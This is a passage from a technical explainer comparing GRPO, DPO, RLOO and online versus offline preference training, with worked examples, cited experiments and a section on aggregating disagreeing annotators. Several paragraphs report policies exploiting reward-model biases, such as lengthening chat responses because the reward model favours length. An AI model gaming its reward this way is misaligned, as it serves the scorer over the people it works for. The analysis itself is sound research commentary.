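| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
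| 5 | −1.33 | −0.39 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | −4.00 | −1.18 | 0 | −3 |

Within a group, RLOO and GRPO advantages are the same up to a constant factor. DPO uses only the ranking, so it pushes the second response up for winning two comparisons, even though its score is just average.

### Two responses with unequal scores

With two responses, GRPO also loses the size of the gap. The mean lies halfway between the two scores and the standard deviation is half the gap, so the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the scores are 7 and 5, 10 and 1, or 1 and 0. The first GRPO update therefore follows

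½(∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)).

DPO's first update is the same expression times β, because h = 0 and so its weight σ(−βh) is ½. If the two scores are equal, both GRPO advantages are zero and the pair provides no training signal, just as a tie provides no preference label for DPO.

*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses this correspondence to argue that GRPO is "secretly" DPO. But its GRPO formula averages over the tokens of each response, so the match is exact only for responses of equal length. If the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one 200, each chosen token gets twice the weight of a rejected one, while DPO weights them equally. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) notes that common software packages default to a version that divides by the total number of tokens in the group. That version restores the match for a single pair.

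Wu and colleagues also calculate the average advantage in two-sample GRPO when answers are scored as right (1) or wrong (0). If the policy answers correctly with probability p, a right answer gets +1 when its partner is wrong and 0 otherwise, which averages 1 − p. A wrong answer gets −p on average. These averages are the rewards minus their mean, so two-sample GRPO follows the ordinary policy gradient for the success rate. With very large groups, GRPO divides these advantages by √(p(1 − p)), which doubles them at p = 50% and multiplies them by ten at p = 1%.

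### What breaks the match?

DPO's weight on a pair falls from 0.5 to 0.12 as βh rises from 0 to 2. If the policy samples the same two responses again, GRPO still gives them advantages of +1 and −1, because the advantages don't depend on how far the policy already separates the two.

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) extends the correspondence to larger groups. Without clipping and with right-or-wrong rewards, a group with m right and n wrong responses out of K gives the update

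(√(mn)/K) × (average gradient of the right responses − average gradient of the wrong ones).

The paper concludes that GRPO and DPO are equivalent "up to positive weighting", but positive weights can change the direction of the total gradient. If one pair pushes a parameter up and another pushes it down equally hard, the parameter stays where it is with equal weights but moves down with weights of 0.12 and 0.5. Any policy gradient method that raises the probability of right answers and lowers that of wrong ones would be equivalent in this sense.

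The KL penalty matters more for where training ends. Wu and colleagues leave it out of their analysis because they say it doesn't alter the core optimisation behaviour. If the reference model answers a prompt correctly 20% of the time, a right answer earns a reward of 1, and β = 1, the RLHF optimum is 40% correct. Two-sample GRPO with the KL penalty also stops there, but without the penalty it continues towards 100%. Online DPO also moves towards 100% if a program supplies the labels, because they then always favour the right answer over a wrong one. It would stop at 40% if the labels followed the Bradley-Terry model.

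Group size can also change where training ends. In the same example with the KL penalty, exact gradient ascent from the reference model stops at about 68% with very large groups, because dividing by √(p(1 − p)) gives the reward more weight. Wu and colleagues say that group size affects only how accurately GRPO estimates its objective, but their calculation shows that the normalisation rescales each prompt. They leave open whether that rescaling helps.

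GRPO and DPO also apply their penalties to different data. GRPO usually adds the KL penalty as a separate term, as in *AMIR-GRPO* (2026), so the penalty acts on sampled responses even when all their scores are equal. DPO puts β inside the log-ratio margin, so it can regularise only through labelled pairs.

When samples are reused for several updates, GRPO follows PPO in clipping the ratio between a sample's probability under the current model and its probability under the model that generated it. DPO has no such limit. If GRPO uses each batch for only one update, the ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect. With more updates, the effect of clipping depends on the version of GRPO. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) clips the ratio for the whole response, while Wu and colleagues clip the ratio for each token. If every token in a 100-token response has become 0.2% more likely, the response's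 ratio is 1.22, which exceeds a limit of 1.2 even though each token's ratio is only 1.002.

### Does GRPO need large groups?

Wu and colleagues compared GRPO using two samples with GRPO using the usual 16, on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They trained on two sets of math problems and evaluated on five benchmarks. The two-sample version kept 98.1% of the 16-sample version's average performance with an eighth of the responses and 21% of the training time.

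Some losses from training with two samples were larger than the average. Training with 16 gave higher mean accuracy over 32 attempts in 19 of 25 comparisons, usually by less than two points but by almost five in one. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, one model solved 56% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts after training with 16 samples, compared with 47% after training with two.

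On hard problems, both answers in a pair are often wrong, which gives no signal. At a success rate of 5%, a pair contains one right and one wrong answer only 9.5% of the time, while a group of 16 contains both 56% of the time. But eight separate pairs, which use as many samples as one group of 16, include at least one useful pair 55% of the time. Wu and colleagues prove a similar result and add that the policy may improve between pairs. They didn't give the two-sample runs those extra attempts in their main experiments, which makes the small loss in accuracy more impressive.

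These results show that GRPO can work without an accurate estimate of the average reward. They are weaker evidence that GRPO works because it resembles DPO, since the main experiments include no DPO runs and the ordinary policy gradient explanation also predicts that two samples give the right update on average.

### Can a different sampler bring online DPO closer to RLHF?

Feng and colleagues write both gradients as averages over pairs of responses. Let Δ be the true reward gap in a pair and Δ̂ the gap in the policy's implicit rewards. Apart from constants, both methods change Δ̂ with a push of

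Δ − Δ̂ for RLHF, and σ(Δ) − σ(Δ̂) for online DPO,

if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and both responses come from the current policy. Both pushes are zero when the gaps match, but DPO's is much weaker where the logistic curve is flat.

Their sampler, PILAF (Policy-Interpolated Learning for Aligned Feedback), compensates by choosing such pairs more often. Part of the time it draws both responses from the policy. Otherwise it draws one from each of two altered policies, with probabilities proportional to

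π^(1+β) π_ref^(−β) and π^(1−β) π_ref^β.

The first exaggerates what training has changed, and the second partly undoes it. At the RLHF optimum of the A, B, C example with β = 1, the first gives 7%, 27% and 66%, and the second is the reference model. The theoretical version of the sampler would use this altered pair 64% of the time. Overall, the chance of drawing a pair rises in proportion to 1/σ′(Δ̂), where σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve. This divides DPO's push by the slope:

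| Current gap Δ̂ | True gap Δ | RLHF push | Online DPO | Online DPO with PILAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.38 | 1.52 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 10 | 2 | 0.0003 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 8 | −2 | −0.0003 | −6.39 |

The last column is close to the RLHF push when the error in the gap is small, but it can be much too weak or too strong when the error is large. Feng and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between the two gradients. The bound is proportional to the mean squared error of the implicit reward gaps times 0.1(1 + e^(2R)), where R is the largest absolute value a reward can have. This factor is 0.84 at R = 1 and about 2,200 at R = 5.

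Shi and colleagues prove that, with the PILAF sampler, online DPO's loss for each prompt has the same gradient as the negative of the RLHF objective, up to a step size and an error term that can grow with the reward scale. They warn that a large error can slow convergence or make training diverge.

The D, E, F example, where the sampler fails to help a misspecified policy, shows how. At the reference model, the true gap between a good answer and F is 12, but PILAF's push is only about 2. If the policy leans slightly towards D, the RLHF gradient moves it further that way, and the push from E against F is then too weak to stop it. Online DPO with PILAF instead underestimates the benefit of leaning towards D and moves the policy back to the reference model.

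If the policy class contains the RLHF optimum and judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, exact DPO training reaches the same final policy with any sampler that covers every response, though the sampler affects how training gets there. With other kinds of preferences, the sampler can also change the final policy. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a unique optimum for each sampling distribution that covers every response, but generally no closed-form expression for it.

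Feng and colleagues simplified the sampler for their experiments so that it used the altered policies exactly half the time. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with β = 0.1, and the same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the results. Online DPO with ordinary sampling reached a reward of −4.96 at a KL divergence of 21.5. With PILAF it reached −4.88 at 15.4, so PILAF mainly kept the model closer to the reference model. Generating a pair with PILAF takes about 50% more computation.

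### Which tokens get the credit?

PPO's critic can give each token a different advantage, while RLOO and standard GRPO give every token in a response the same one. DPO gets only one label for each pair of responses, but its optimum also distributes credit between tokens. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) develop this interpretation in *From r to Q\**, treating each token as an action and the text so far as the state.

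A response's implicit reward is the sum of β log(π/π_ref) over its tokens. At the RLHF optimum, each term equals the change in q* that the token causes, where q* is the value from the optimal token probabilities given earlier. In the example with "Carefully" and "Obviously", q* is 1.07 before the first word, 1.43 after "Carefully" and 0.49 after "Obviously". With β = 1, the log-ratios are:

| Response | Opening | Answer | Total |
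|---|---|---|---|
| Carefully, right | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Carefully, wrong | 0.36 | −1.43 | −1.07 |
| Obviously, right | −0.58 | 1.51 | 0.93 |
| Obviously, wrong | −0.58 | −0.49 | −1.07 |

The gap between right and wrong answers is 2 for every opening, which matches the true reward gap. The opening "Carefully" still becomes more probable, although no judge rates openings separately.

This describes the optimum, and DPO needs suitable pairs to find it. If the two answers in every pair share the same opening, the opening's log-ratio cancels and DPO doesn't directly train the model to prefer "Carefully". Online sampling can supply pairs with different openings. PILAF also relies on the token-level reading. It samples from its altered policies by adjusting the policy's scores for each next token, which assumes that the implicit reward is meaningful for unfinished responses.

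### Does online DPO reduce to finetuning on the winners?

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan et al., 2025) claims that online DPO effectively reduces to SFT on the chosen responses. This holds exactly for the average first update. Both responses come from the policy, so their gradients ∇log π sum to zero on average. The rejected response's average gradient is therefore the negative of the chosen one's, and subtracting it just doubles the SFT update.

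In the A, B, C example, the reference model writes the three responses 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. They make up 47%, 37% and 16% of the winners of random pairs, and 73%, 23% and 4% of the losers. The winners' shares differ from the reference model's by −13, +7 and +6 percentage points, and from the losers' by twice as much. A similar reduction holds if the chosen responses come from elsewhere and the rejected ones are random samples from the policy, because the rejected gradients then average to zero.

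The reduction also needs every pair to have the same weight, which is true only while βh is close to zero. As the policy moves, DPO's weights start to keep it near the reference model, but SFT on winners doesn't limit how far it moves. If each round of SFT reproduces the winners exactly, C's share rises from 10% to 16%, 24%, 35% and 48% over four rounds and eventually approaches 100%. With online DPO, β = 1 and a fixed reference model, it stops at 34%.

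Even when SFT and online DPO have the same average update, online DPO's update is less noisy because it also uses the rejected response. SFT has to count each chosen response twice to match online DPO's average update, which gives about double the variance if chosen and rejected gradients vary equally. Wu and colleagues make a related argument for GRPO, but theirs requires the gradients of right and wrong responses to be positively correlated. Responses to the same prompt are sampled independently, so a correlation can come only from differences between prompts.

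In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) compared offline SFT and DPO on the same chosen responses. They had two models, with 3 and 9 billion parameters, write 64 responses to each prompt and used the one that a reward model scored highest as the chosen response. DPO also used a rejected response that scored about two standard deviations below the mean. When they trained separately on each of seven languages, SFT lowered the smaller model's average benchmark score by 3.0 to 10.6 points, while DPO changed it by at most 0.4. The larger model also did better with DPO than with SFT in every language.

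This experiment does not meet the conditions for the reduction, because it selects the rejected response by its score. The learning rate for SFT was also 40 times the rate for DPO, so the damage may come from larger steps as well as from the missing rejected responses.

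## Why does training on fresh samples often work better, and when does it not?

Suppose two teams start with the same preference pairs. One trains a policy on them with offline DPO. The other uses them to train a reward model, then samples responses from its own policy throughout training and uses the reward model to pick the winners. The second team usually ends up with the better policy, even though it has no more information about what the judges like. Its reward model was trained only on the original labels, and the new responses come from the policy itself. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that passing the labels through a reward model can only lose information, and that sampling from the policy can't create any.

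The benefit of fresh samples is puzzling only when the reward model that scores them was trained on the same labels as the offline policy, because its scores then add no new information about preferences. In most reinforcement learning, the scores do add information. A program learning a game gets its true score after every attempt. A program that checks maths answers, or a reward model trained on other data, also provides new information with every label.

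Fresh samples could still help despite the information argument, because it does not account for how hard the information is to use. A policy of limited size with limited training may learn more from the same labels in one form than in another.

### Are the fresh data simply better data?

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training with the same loss, IPO. In place of human judges, an 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled four public datasets and evaluated the final policies. A second preference model, trained only on the relabelled data, labelled responses during online training. This model and the policies each had 770 million parameters.

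At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally won more often. Their best checkpoints also beat the best offline ones on all four datasets, with larger margins on summarisation and helpfulness. Tuning doesn't explain the gap, because Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for the offline runs, but only used one configuration for the online runs, taken from earlier work that had tuned it on the summarisation data.

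They then tested whether online training works better because it sees a wider range of responses. They saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from numerical noise. Shuffling them removed most of the benefit on three of the four datasets, where the new policy barely improved on ordinary offline training. On the fourth, a dataset of votes from Chat Arena, training on the shuffled pairs came close to online training.

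Shuffling could have done harm by leaving some of the early, weak responses until the end. So Tang and colleagues also had the finished online policies write both responses in every pair, and the 11-billion-parameter model label them. Offline training on these much better responses improved only slightly on the starting model. Pairs of excellent responses don't correct the starting model's mistakes, just as comparing the two good responses in the example, D and E, gives no evidence against the bad one, F, which the reference model writes a third of the time.

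Tang and colleagues regard this result as a failure of existing theory because they think the theory predicts an improvement over the model that generated the data. But IPO's optimum is a reweighted version of the reference model. If the model that generated the data is far from the reference model, the KL penalty can make the optimum worse than the model that generated the data.

Offline training improved when the responses came from a policy close to the starting one. Tajwar and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion. In Zhang, Basirat and Elliott's summary, a policy's own mediocre responses are better training data than responses from elsewhere. Tang and colleagues also found that the gap between online and offline training persisted with larger policies and with a loss that is closer to SFT than IPO is.

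In CROCO, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott ran a related test with offline DPO. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on pairs of its own responses, and separately on pairs from a 3-billion-parameter model. When they trained on all seven languages together, the larger model's own pairs raised its average score by 0.4 points, and the smaller model's pairs raised it by 0.2. Its own pairs gave the better result in five languages. The researchers conclude that the origin of the responses matters and not their quality, but the only outside responses came from a smaller model, so the test can't separate origin from quality.

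### How fresh do the samples have to be?

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* directly tests the effect of sample freshness. It trains Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varies how many updates pass before the model generating the responses is synced with the model being trained. The offline version never syncs them, so the initial model generates every response, while the online version syncs them after every update. The paper also runs GRPO online.

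In every version, the same program compared each maths answer with the known one, and the same public reward model scored the chat responses. For chat, DPO trained on the best and worst responses.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% | 38.2% |
| DPO, new samples every 100 updates | 58.9% | 39.3% | – | – |
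| DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% | 43.0% |
| DPO, every 5 updates | – | – | 78.7% | 49.8% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% | 54.3% |

The first two columns show accuracy on maths problems, and the last two show results on chat benchmarks, with length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2. All the versions trained on new samples clearly beat offline DPO. Whether online DPO or GRPO scores higher depends on the benchmark.

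In maths, samples up to 100 updates old worked as well as fresh ones. In chat, refreshing the samples every 100 updates made training unstable, but refreshing them every 5 or 10 gave most of the benefit. Similarly, when Tang and colleagues shuffled the order of the online pairs slightly, performance held up, and it fell sharply only with heavier shuffling. Training therefore doesn't have to be strictly online, as long as the responses come from a policy close to the current one.

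Refreshing the samples less often also speeds up training, because other machines can generate and score the next batch of responses while the policy trains on the previous one.

The comparison overstates the value of freshness in one respect, since some of the gap may come from online runs having more labelled data. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts, so at 32 updates per pass, a full run of 1,500 updates goes through them about 47 times. An offline run of that length would reuse the same pairs on each pass, while an online run gets new responses and new labels. Both judges' labels draw on outside knowledge, so each newly labelled response adds information.

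### Does online training win because it has a better judge?

Zhang, Zhou and Cai argue that earlier work overlooked the quality of the judge. Their DP3O method trains a policy on a reward model's win probabilities. They compared offline DPO with three rounds of iterative DPO, training Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on 4,700 prompts from single-turn conversations in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A reward model based on Mistral-7B supplied the original labels and judged the results.

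For iterative DPO, they trained a separate reward model on the original labels, starting from the same SFT model as the policy. Each round used a third of the prompts. The policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. Iterative DPO beat offline DPO at both sizes.

They then replaced the reward model with the policy's own implicit reward. With the 2.8-billion-parameter policy, the win rates, averaged over two sets of opponents, were:

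| Responses | Training signal | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | Original labels (DPO) | 63.3% |
| Original pairs | Labels and the reward model's probabilities (DP3O) | 68.0% |
| Fresh | Winners according to the implicit reward | 66.8% |
| Fresh | Winners according to the reward model (iterative DPO) | 72.7% |
| Fresh | The reward model's probabilities (iterative DP3O) | 74.3% |

Fresh responses seem to help more when the judge is better, so it makes little sense to assign each a fixed share of the gain over offline DPO. With the implicit reward as the judge, fresh responses add 3.5 points to offline DPO, and switching to the reward model adds another 5.9. Calculated this way, the judge accounts for most of the gain, as Zhang, Zhou and Cai claim. But using the reward model's probabilities without any fresh responses adds 4.7 points, and fresh responses then add 6.3, so in this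 order freshness contributes more than the judge.

The comparison of judges may also be unequal. Zhang, Zhou and Cai write that they used the same learning rate and batch size throughout, but in their appendix the reward model has ten times the policy's learning rate and twice its batch size. The implicit reward might have done better with more tuning.

Two other experiments show that a better judge can't be the only cause. In the Llama comparison, offline and online DPO used the same judge, and online DPO still did better. In Tang and colleagues' test with shuffled data, the learned preference model had labelled every pair, so the offline policy benefited from its judgement too, but it still did worse on three of the four datasets.

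### Why do implicit rewards generalise worse?

In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the separate preference models classified 70% to 90% of the training pairs correctly, while the offline policies peaked at around 70%. The preference models took both responses as input together, which may have made the task easier. Zhang, Zhou and Cai's reward model scores one response at a time, as in RLHF, and it still beat the implicit reward at finding the best and the worst of 2 to 16 new responses. It also came closer to the true preference probabilities. Lin and colleagues (2024) likewise describe the "limited generalization capability" of DPO's implicit reward.

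A small example shows one reason fresh samples often help. Suppose the training data rank the answer "good" above "bad", and we test whether the model ranks "fine" above "poor". A reward model turns each finished answer into a list of features. Suppose one feature measures how positive the answer is, with values of 1 for "good", −1 for "bad", 0.8 for "fine" and −0.8 for "poor". If training gives this feature a weight of 0.5, "good" gets a reward of 0.5 and "bad" gets −0.5. The same weight gives "fine" a reward of 0.4 and "poor" −0.4, so the model gives "fine" a 69% chance of being preferred to "poor".

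A policy has a separate set of output weights for each token. If training changes only this last layer, DPO raises the score of "good" and lowers that of "bad", but leaves the scores of "fine" and "poor" unchanged. The implicit reward gap between "fine" and "poor" therefore stays at 0, which corresponds to a 50% chance that "fine" is preferred. In a real network, training also changes the earlier layers, so the score of "fine" may move too. But as with "No", "Never" and "Yes", the direction depends on the token vectors and may be wrong.

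Zhang, Zhou and Cai point out that the last layer of Pythia-1.4B has 2,048 weights in a reward model and about 103 million in the policy. They suggest that the policy's extra flexibility explains why the implicit reward could memorise random labels and the reward model couldn't. But the layers below are the same in both, and are large enough to memorise a small dataset. The implicit reward also adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens in a response, so the same learning rate can change it much faster. The experiment therefore shows that an implicit reward fits noise more readily, which is enough to make it less accurate at judging responses, but not that the reward model lacks the capacity to fit noise.

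Their theorem makes a related point. With n pairs and a class of N possible preference models that includes the true one, the expected squared error of the best-fitting model is at most

2 log(N/δ)/n, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The error is the squared Hellinger distance, which ranges from 0 to 2. With 4,700 pairs and δ = 5%, the upper bound on the error is 0.10 for a class of 10¹⁰⁰ models and 0.98 for a class of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The smaller class has a better guarantee, but its actual error may not be lower.

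A policy that classifies a fixed set of pairs more accurately does not necessarily write better responses. Among the offline policies that Tang and colleagues trained, accuracy and win rate were hardly related. The online policies wrote the best responses, yet classified fewer than half of the original pairs correctly. Online training keeps moving to new responses, so the policy doesn't need to classify the old ones well. A good judge is useful because it can label the policy's current responses, though it becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the original data.

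### Is checking easier than writing?

Many problems have a generation-verification gap, meaning that a good response is easier to recognise than to produce. Swamy and colleagues examined several explanations for the success of online training, in theory and in experiments, and found the most support for one based on this gap. In this explanation, the reward model that checks responses is relatively simple and therefore easy to learn. Reinforcement learning then limits the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward model.

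Suppose there are 1,000 prompts with ten possible responses each, and the judges follow one of 100 known rules. Each rule has one best response to each prompt. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ policies that choose one response to each prompt, but at most 100 of them are best under some rule. Seven well-chosen comparisons could be enough to identify the rule, because seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 128 cases. A learner that treats all 10¹⁰⁰⁰ policies as equally plausible needs at least 3,322 such answers.

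The reward model's advantage in this example comes from assuming that the judges follow a simple rule, not from any extra information about them. An offline learner that considered only the 100 policies would do just as well, in line with the proof that DPO and RLHF agree when their classes match. In practice, the only known way to restrict a language model to the policies that are optimal for simple rewards is to train a reward model and then optimise against it.

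The explanation also implies that online training should have no advantage when judging a response is as hard as writing one. If every prompt had its own unrelated rule for what makes a response good, a reward model would have as much to learn as a policy. The advantage should also disappear when responses are very short. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", identifying the better answer is the same task as producing it.

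The results on implicit rewards fit this account, and so does Shi and colleagues' proof that a reward model can need less data than a policy. The maths results fit it less well. Offline DPO scored about five points below online DPO on Math500, even though both used the same checker, a fixed program that needed no training. The gap therefore can't be due to the checker being easy to learn. Either the policy benefited from training on its current mistakes, or the additional labels helped.

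### When do fresh samples fail to help?

Training on fresh samples can do harm when the judge labeling them is unreliable. In Zhang, Zhou and Cai's runs with 30% of labels flipped, iterative DPO had a win rate of 54.4%, better than offline DPO but worse than DP3O. With 45% flipped, its win rate was 19.3% after the first round, 12.8% after the second and 11.3% after the third, compared with 37.6% for offline DPO. By the end, it beat its own starting model on only 16.8% of prompts, well below the 50% expected if it had learned nothing.

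Using a reward model to pick the best and worst of eight responses probably made this worse, because the responses it picks tend to be the ones it scores least accurately. The policy then learns these errors and generates more responses that fit them, which the reward model labels in the next round. Offline DPO also learns from wrong labels, but the errors don't feed back into its data.

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott found a case in which online DPO failed to help even though they added no noise. They trained EuroLLM-9B on Danish data and used the same public reward model to score responses for offline and online DPO. Offline DPO improved the average benchmark score by about 0.6 points by step 200 and kept the gain. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model and varied more.

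They attribute this to the reward model being external to the policy. In their account, a policy trained online exploits the reward model's biases by finding responses that the reward model overrates and writing more of them. Offline DPO largely avoids this because the reward model only labels responses from the initial policy, before training starts.

This could happen, but the experiment doesn't demonstrate it. Exploitation should raise the reward-model score while other measures of quality fall, and Zhang, Basirat and Elliott report only the benchmark scores. A policy that stays close to its starting point may also have learned little. The online runs had 16 responses per prompt to choose from, compared with 64 offline. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 64 is on average 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.8 for the best of 16, so the online pairs may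 have carried a weaker signal. The test covered one language and one model, and Zhang, Basirat and Elliott call it suggestive.

The Llama experiments, where online training did well overall, provide more direct evidence of exploitation. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* reports that responses to chat prompts generally became longer during training because the reward model favoured length. The researchers countered this by using a length-corrected reward to choose checkpoints. Online DPO on chat prompts alone, with a reward model that didn't check mathematics, also lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and maths prompts together brought the score to 57.3%, almost as high as training on maths alone.

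Fresh samples can also cost more than they are worth. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching the web. When they tried GRPO, 50 steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They therefore trained the final model offline, with SFT and then DPO on its own earlier attempts. It scored 26.6% on BrowseComp-ZH, a benchmark of difficult search questions in Chinese. That was above the larger WebSailor-32B (25.5%) but below WebExplorer-8B (31.8%), both of which were trained with online reinforcement learning.

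These models learned from different data, so the comparison shows that offline training can be competitive, but not that online training adds nothing. Zhou and colleagues provide more telling evidence by listing two systems' scores before and after reinforcement learning. On the same benchmark, one system's score rose from 28.3% to 44.1%, while the other's fell from 15.7% to 15.1%.

### Which experiment would separate the explanations?

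The evidence supports two explanations together. A separate reward model often learns more from the same labels than an implicit reward does, and training on fresh samples uses that model to score the mistakes the policy currently makes. Either one helps without the other, though the gain from fresh samples depends on how reliably they are judged.

No experiment here varies these causes independently. Zhang, Zhou and Cai come closest. In the first round of their iterative DPO, the reward model picked winners among new responses from the initial policy. The resulting policy had a 41.2% win rate, but it had trained on only a third of the prompts, so this figure isn't comparable with the results for the full set. Without a run on all the prompts, it is hard to tell whether iterative DPO gains from fresh responses or just from having more labelled responses.

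A better test would train a reward model and an implicit reward on the same human labels, tuning each separately. Each would then label responses from the initial policy in one run and from the current policy in another, with the same number of pairs and updates in all four runs. If freshness matters by itself, training on current responses should work better whichever of the two labels them. The reward model should give better results even on the initial policy's responses if the choice of labeler matters by itself.

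To find out whether the generation-verification gap explains these effects, the team could repeat the test on a task where checking an answer is no easier than writing one. If the gap is the cause, the advantage of online training should disappear. To detect exploitation of the judge, the team would also have to track both the judge's score and an independent measure of quality throughout training.

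## What do these methods optimise when people disagree?

Suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer. Of the annotators, 60% prefer short to medium and medium to long. The other 40% prefer medium to long and long to short. Each annotator is consistent, but no reward function can reproduce their combined choices under the Bradley-Terry model. The short answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, so the model implies that the medium and long answers have equal rewards and would split their comparisons evenly, but every annotator prefers medium to long.

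A reward model trained on these comparisons has to compromise. With unlimited data and all three pairs equally common, it gives the medium answer a reward of 0.31, the short one 0 and the long one −1.24:

| Comparison | Annotators | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Short beats medium | 60% | 42% |
| Short beats long | 60% | 78% |
| Medium beats long | 100% | 82% |

The medium answer gets the highest reward, although most annotators prefer the short one to it. The fit matches each answer's total wins, so the rewards rank the answers by average win rate, which is 70% for medium, 60% for short and 20% for long.

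### The Borda count

Ranking options by their average win rate is a voting rule called the Borda count. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a reward model with no restrictions on its scores follows this rule if all pairs are equally common. The resulting ranking need not match anyone's preferences. In this example, no annotator ranks the answers medium, short, long.

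The ranking also depends on which other responses are in the data. If a model writes both responses in each pair independently, each opponent counts in proportion to how often the model writes it. If the model writes the short and medium answers equally often, the medium answer comes first only when the long one makes up more than 20% of the responses. Below 20%, the short answer comes first, even though people's preferences are the same.

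*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the Borda count can pass over an option that, like the short answer here, beats every other option head-to-head. It also reports Dai and Fleisig's caution about comparing RLHF with voting, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model has a vast space of possible responses and the data change as the model changes.

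Annotators can also gain by lying. If everyone in the 60% group claims to prefer long to medium, the medium answer's average win rate falls from 70% to 40%, and the group's favourite, the short answer, wins with 60%. The short answer takes the lead once more than a third of the group, or 20% of all annotators, lie in this way.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed. In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention it less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

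One natural goal is to maximise average utility, where utility is how much a response is worth to a given person. Comparisons don't always contain enough information to do this. Here are two populations that make exactly the same choices between the short, medium and long answers, if everyone always picks the answer they value more:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1: utility to the 60% | 10 | 1 | 0 |
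| Population 1: utility to the 40% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Population 1: average** | **6.0** | **1.4** | **0.4** |
| Population 2: utility to the 60% | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Population 2: utility to the 40% | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| **Population 2: average** | **6.0** | **9.4** | **2.0** |

For the first population, the short answer is best, and for the second, the medium one is, but the Borda count picks the medium answer both times. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm that uses only comparisons can always recover the order of average utilities, even with unlimited data. Borda recovers it if the hidden context acts like independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution for every response, so disagreement isn't always a problem.

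One test of this effect used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which annotators judged some pairs by one criterion and some by the other. Reward models scored a safe and a harmful response to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into answering harmfully. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful response 3.7% of the time, one trained only on the helpfulness labels 52.4%, and one trained on both 25.1%.

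As a remedy, they propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. Judging each response by a score near the bottom of its range penalises responses that people disagree about. This reduced the rate on the combined data to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The experiment compared reward models and didn't train a chatbot with them.

### Why agreement between DPO and RLHF is not reassuring

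DPO and RLHF still reach the same policy when annotators disagree, because the equivalence proof for matching reward and policy classes doesn't assume that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the reference model writes each of the three answers a third of the time and β = 1, both methods produce a policy that writes the short answer 38% of the time, the medium one 51% and the long one 11%. At β = 0.1, both write the medium answer about 95% of the time. IPO, which maximises the average win rate, would also favour the medium answer. The fact that these methods agree is therefore not evidence that any of them serves the population well.

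Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far a method can fall short of the best achievable average utility. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, for the worst possible population. A distortion of 2 means that average utility can be as low as half the best achievable. If KL divergence from the reference model is limited, the comparison includes only policies within that limit.

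Each user chooses one response over another with probability σ(κ × the difference in utility). (The paper writes β for κ, but this β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) If a user picks a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, κ is 4.6.

Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose 19% of users assign a utility of 1 to one special response and 0 to all others. The remaining 81% assign 0 to the special response and 0.1 to all others. The minority almost always chooses the special response, while the majority rejects it only 61% of the time, so the special response wins about half of its comparisons. It therefore looks the same as the other responses in the data, even though its average utility is 0.19 and theirs is 0.08.

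With unlimited data, Gölz and colleagues prove these bounds for large κ:

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about κ, at most of order κ² | Can grow exponentially with κ |
| Nash learning | About κ/2 | About κ/2 |

If each user gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 2/κ of the best achievable average utility. At κ = 4.6, the exact guarantee for Nash learning is 1/2.34, or about 43%, compared with only 18% for RLHF without a KL limit.

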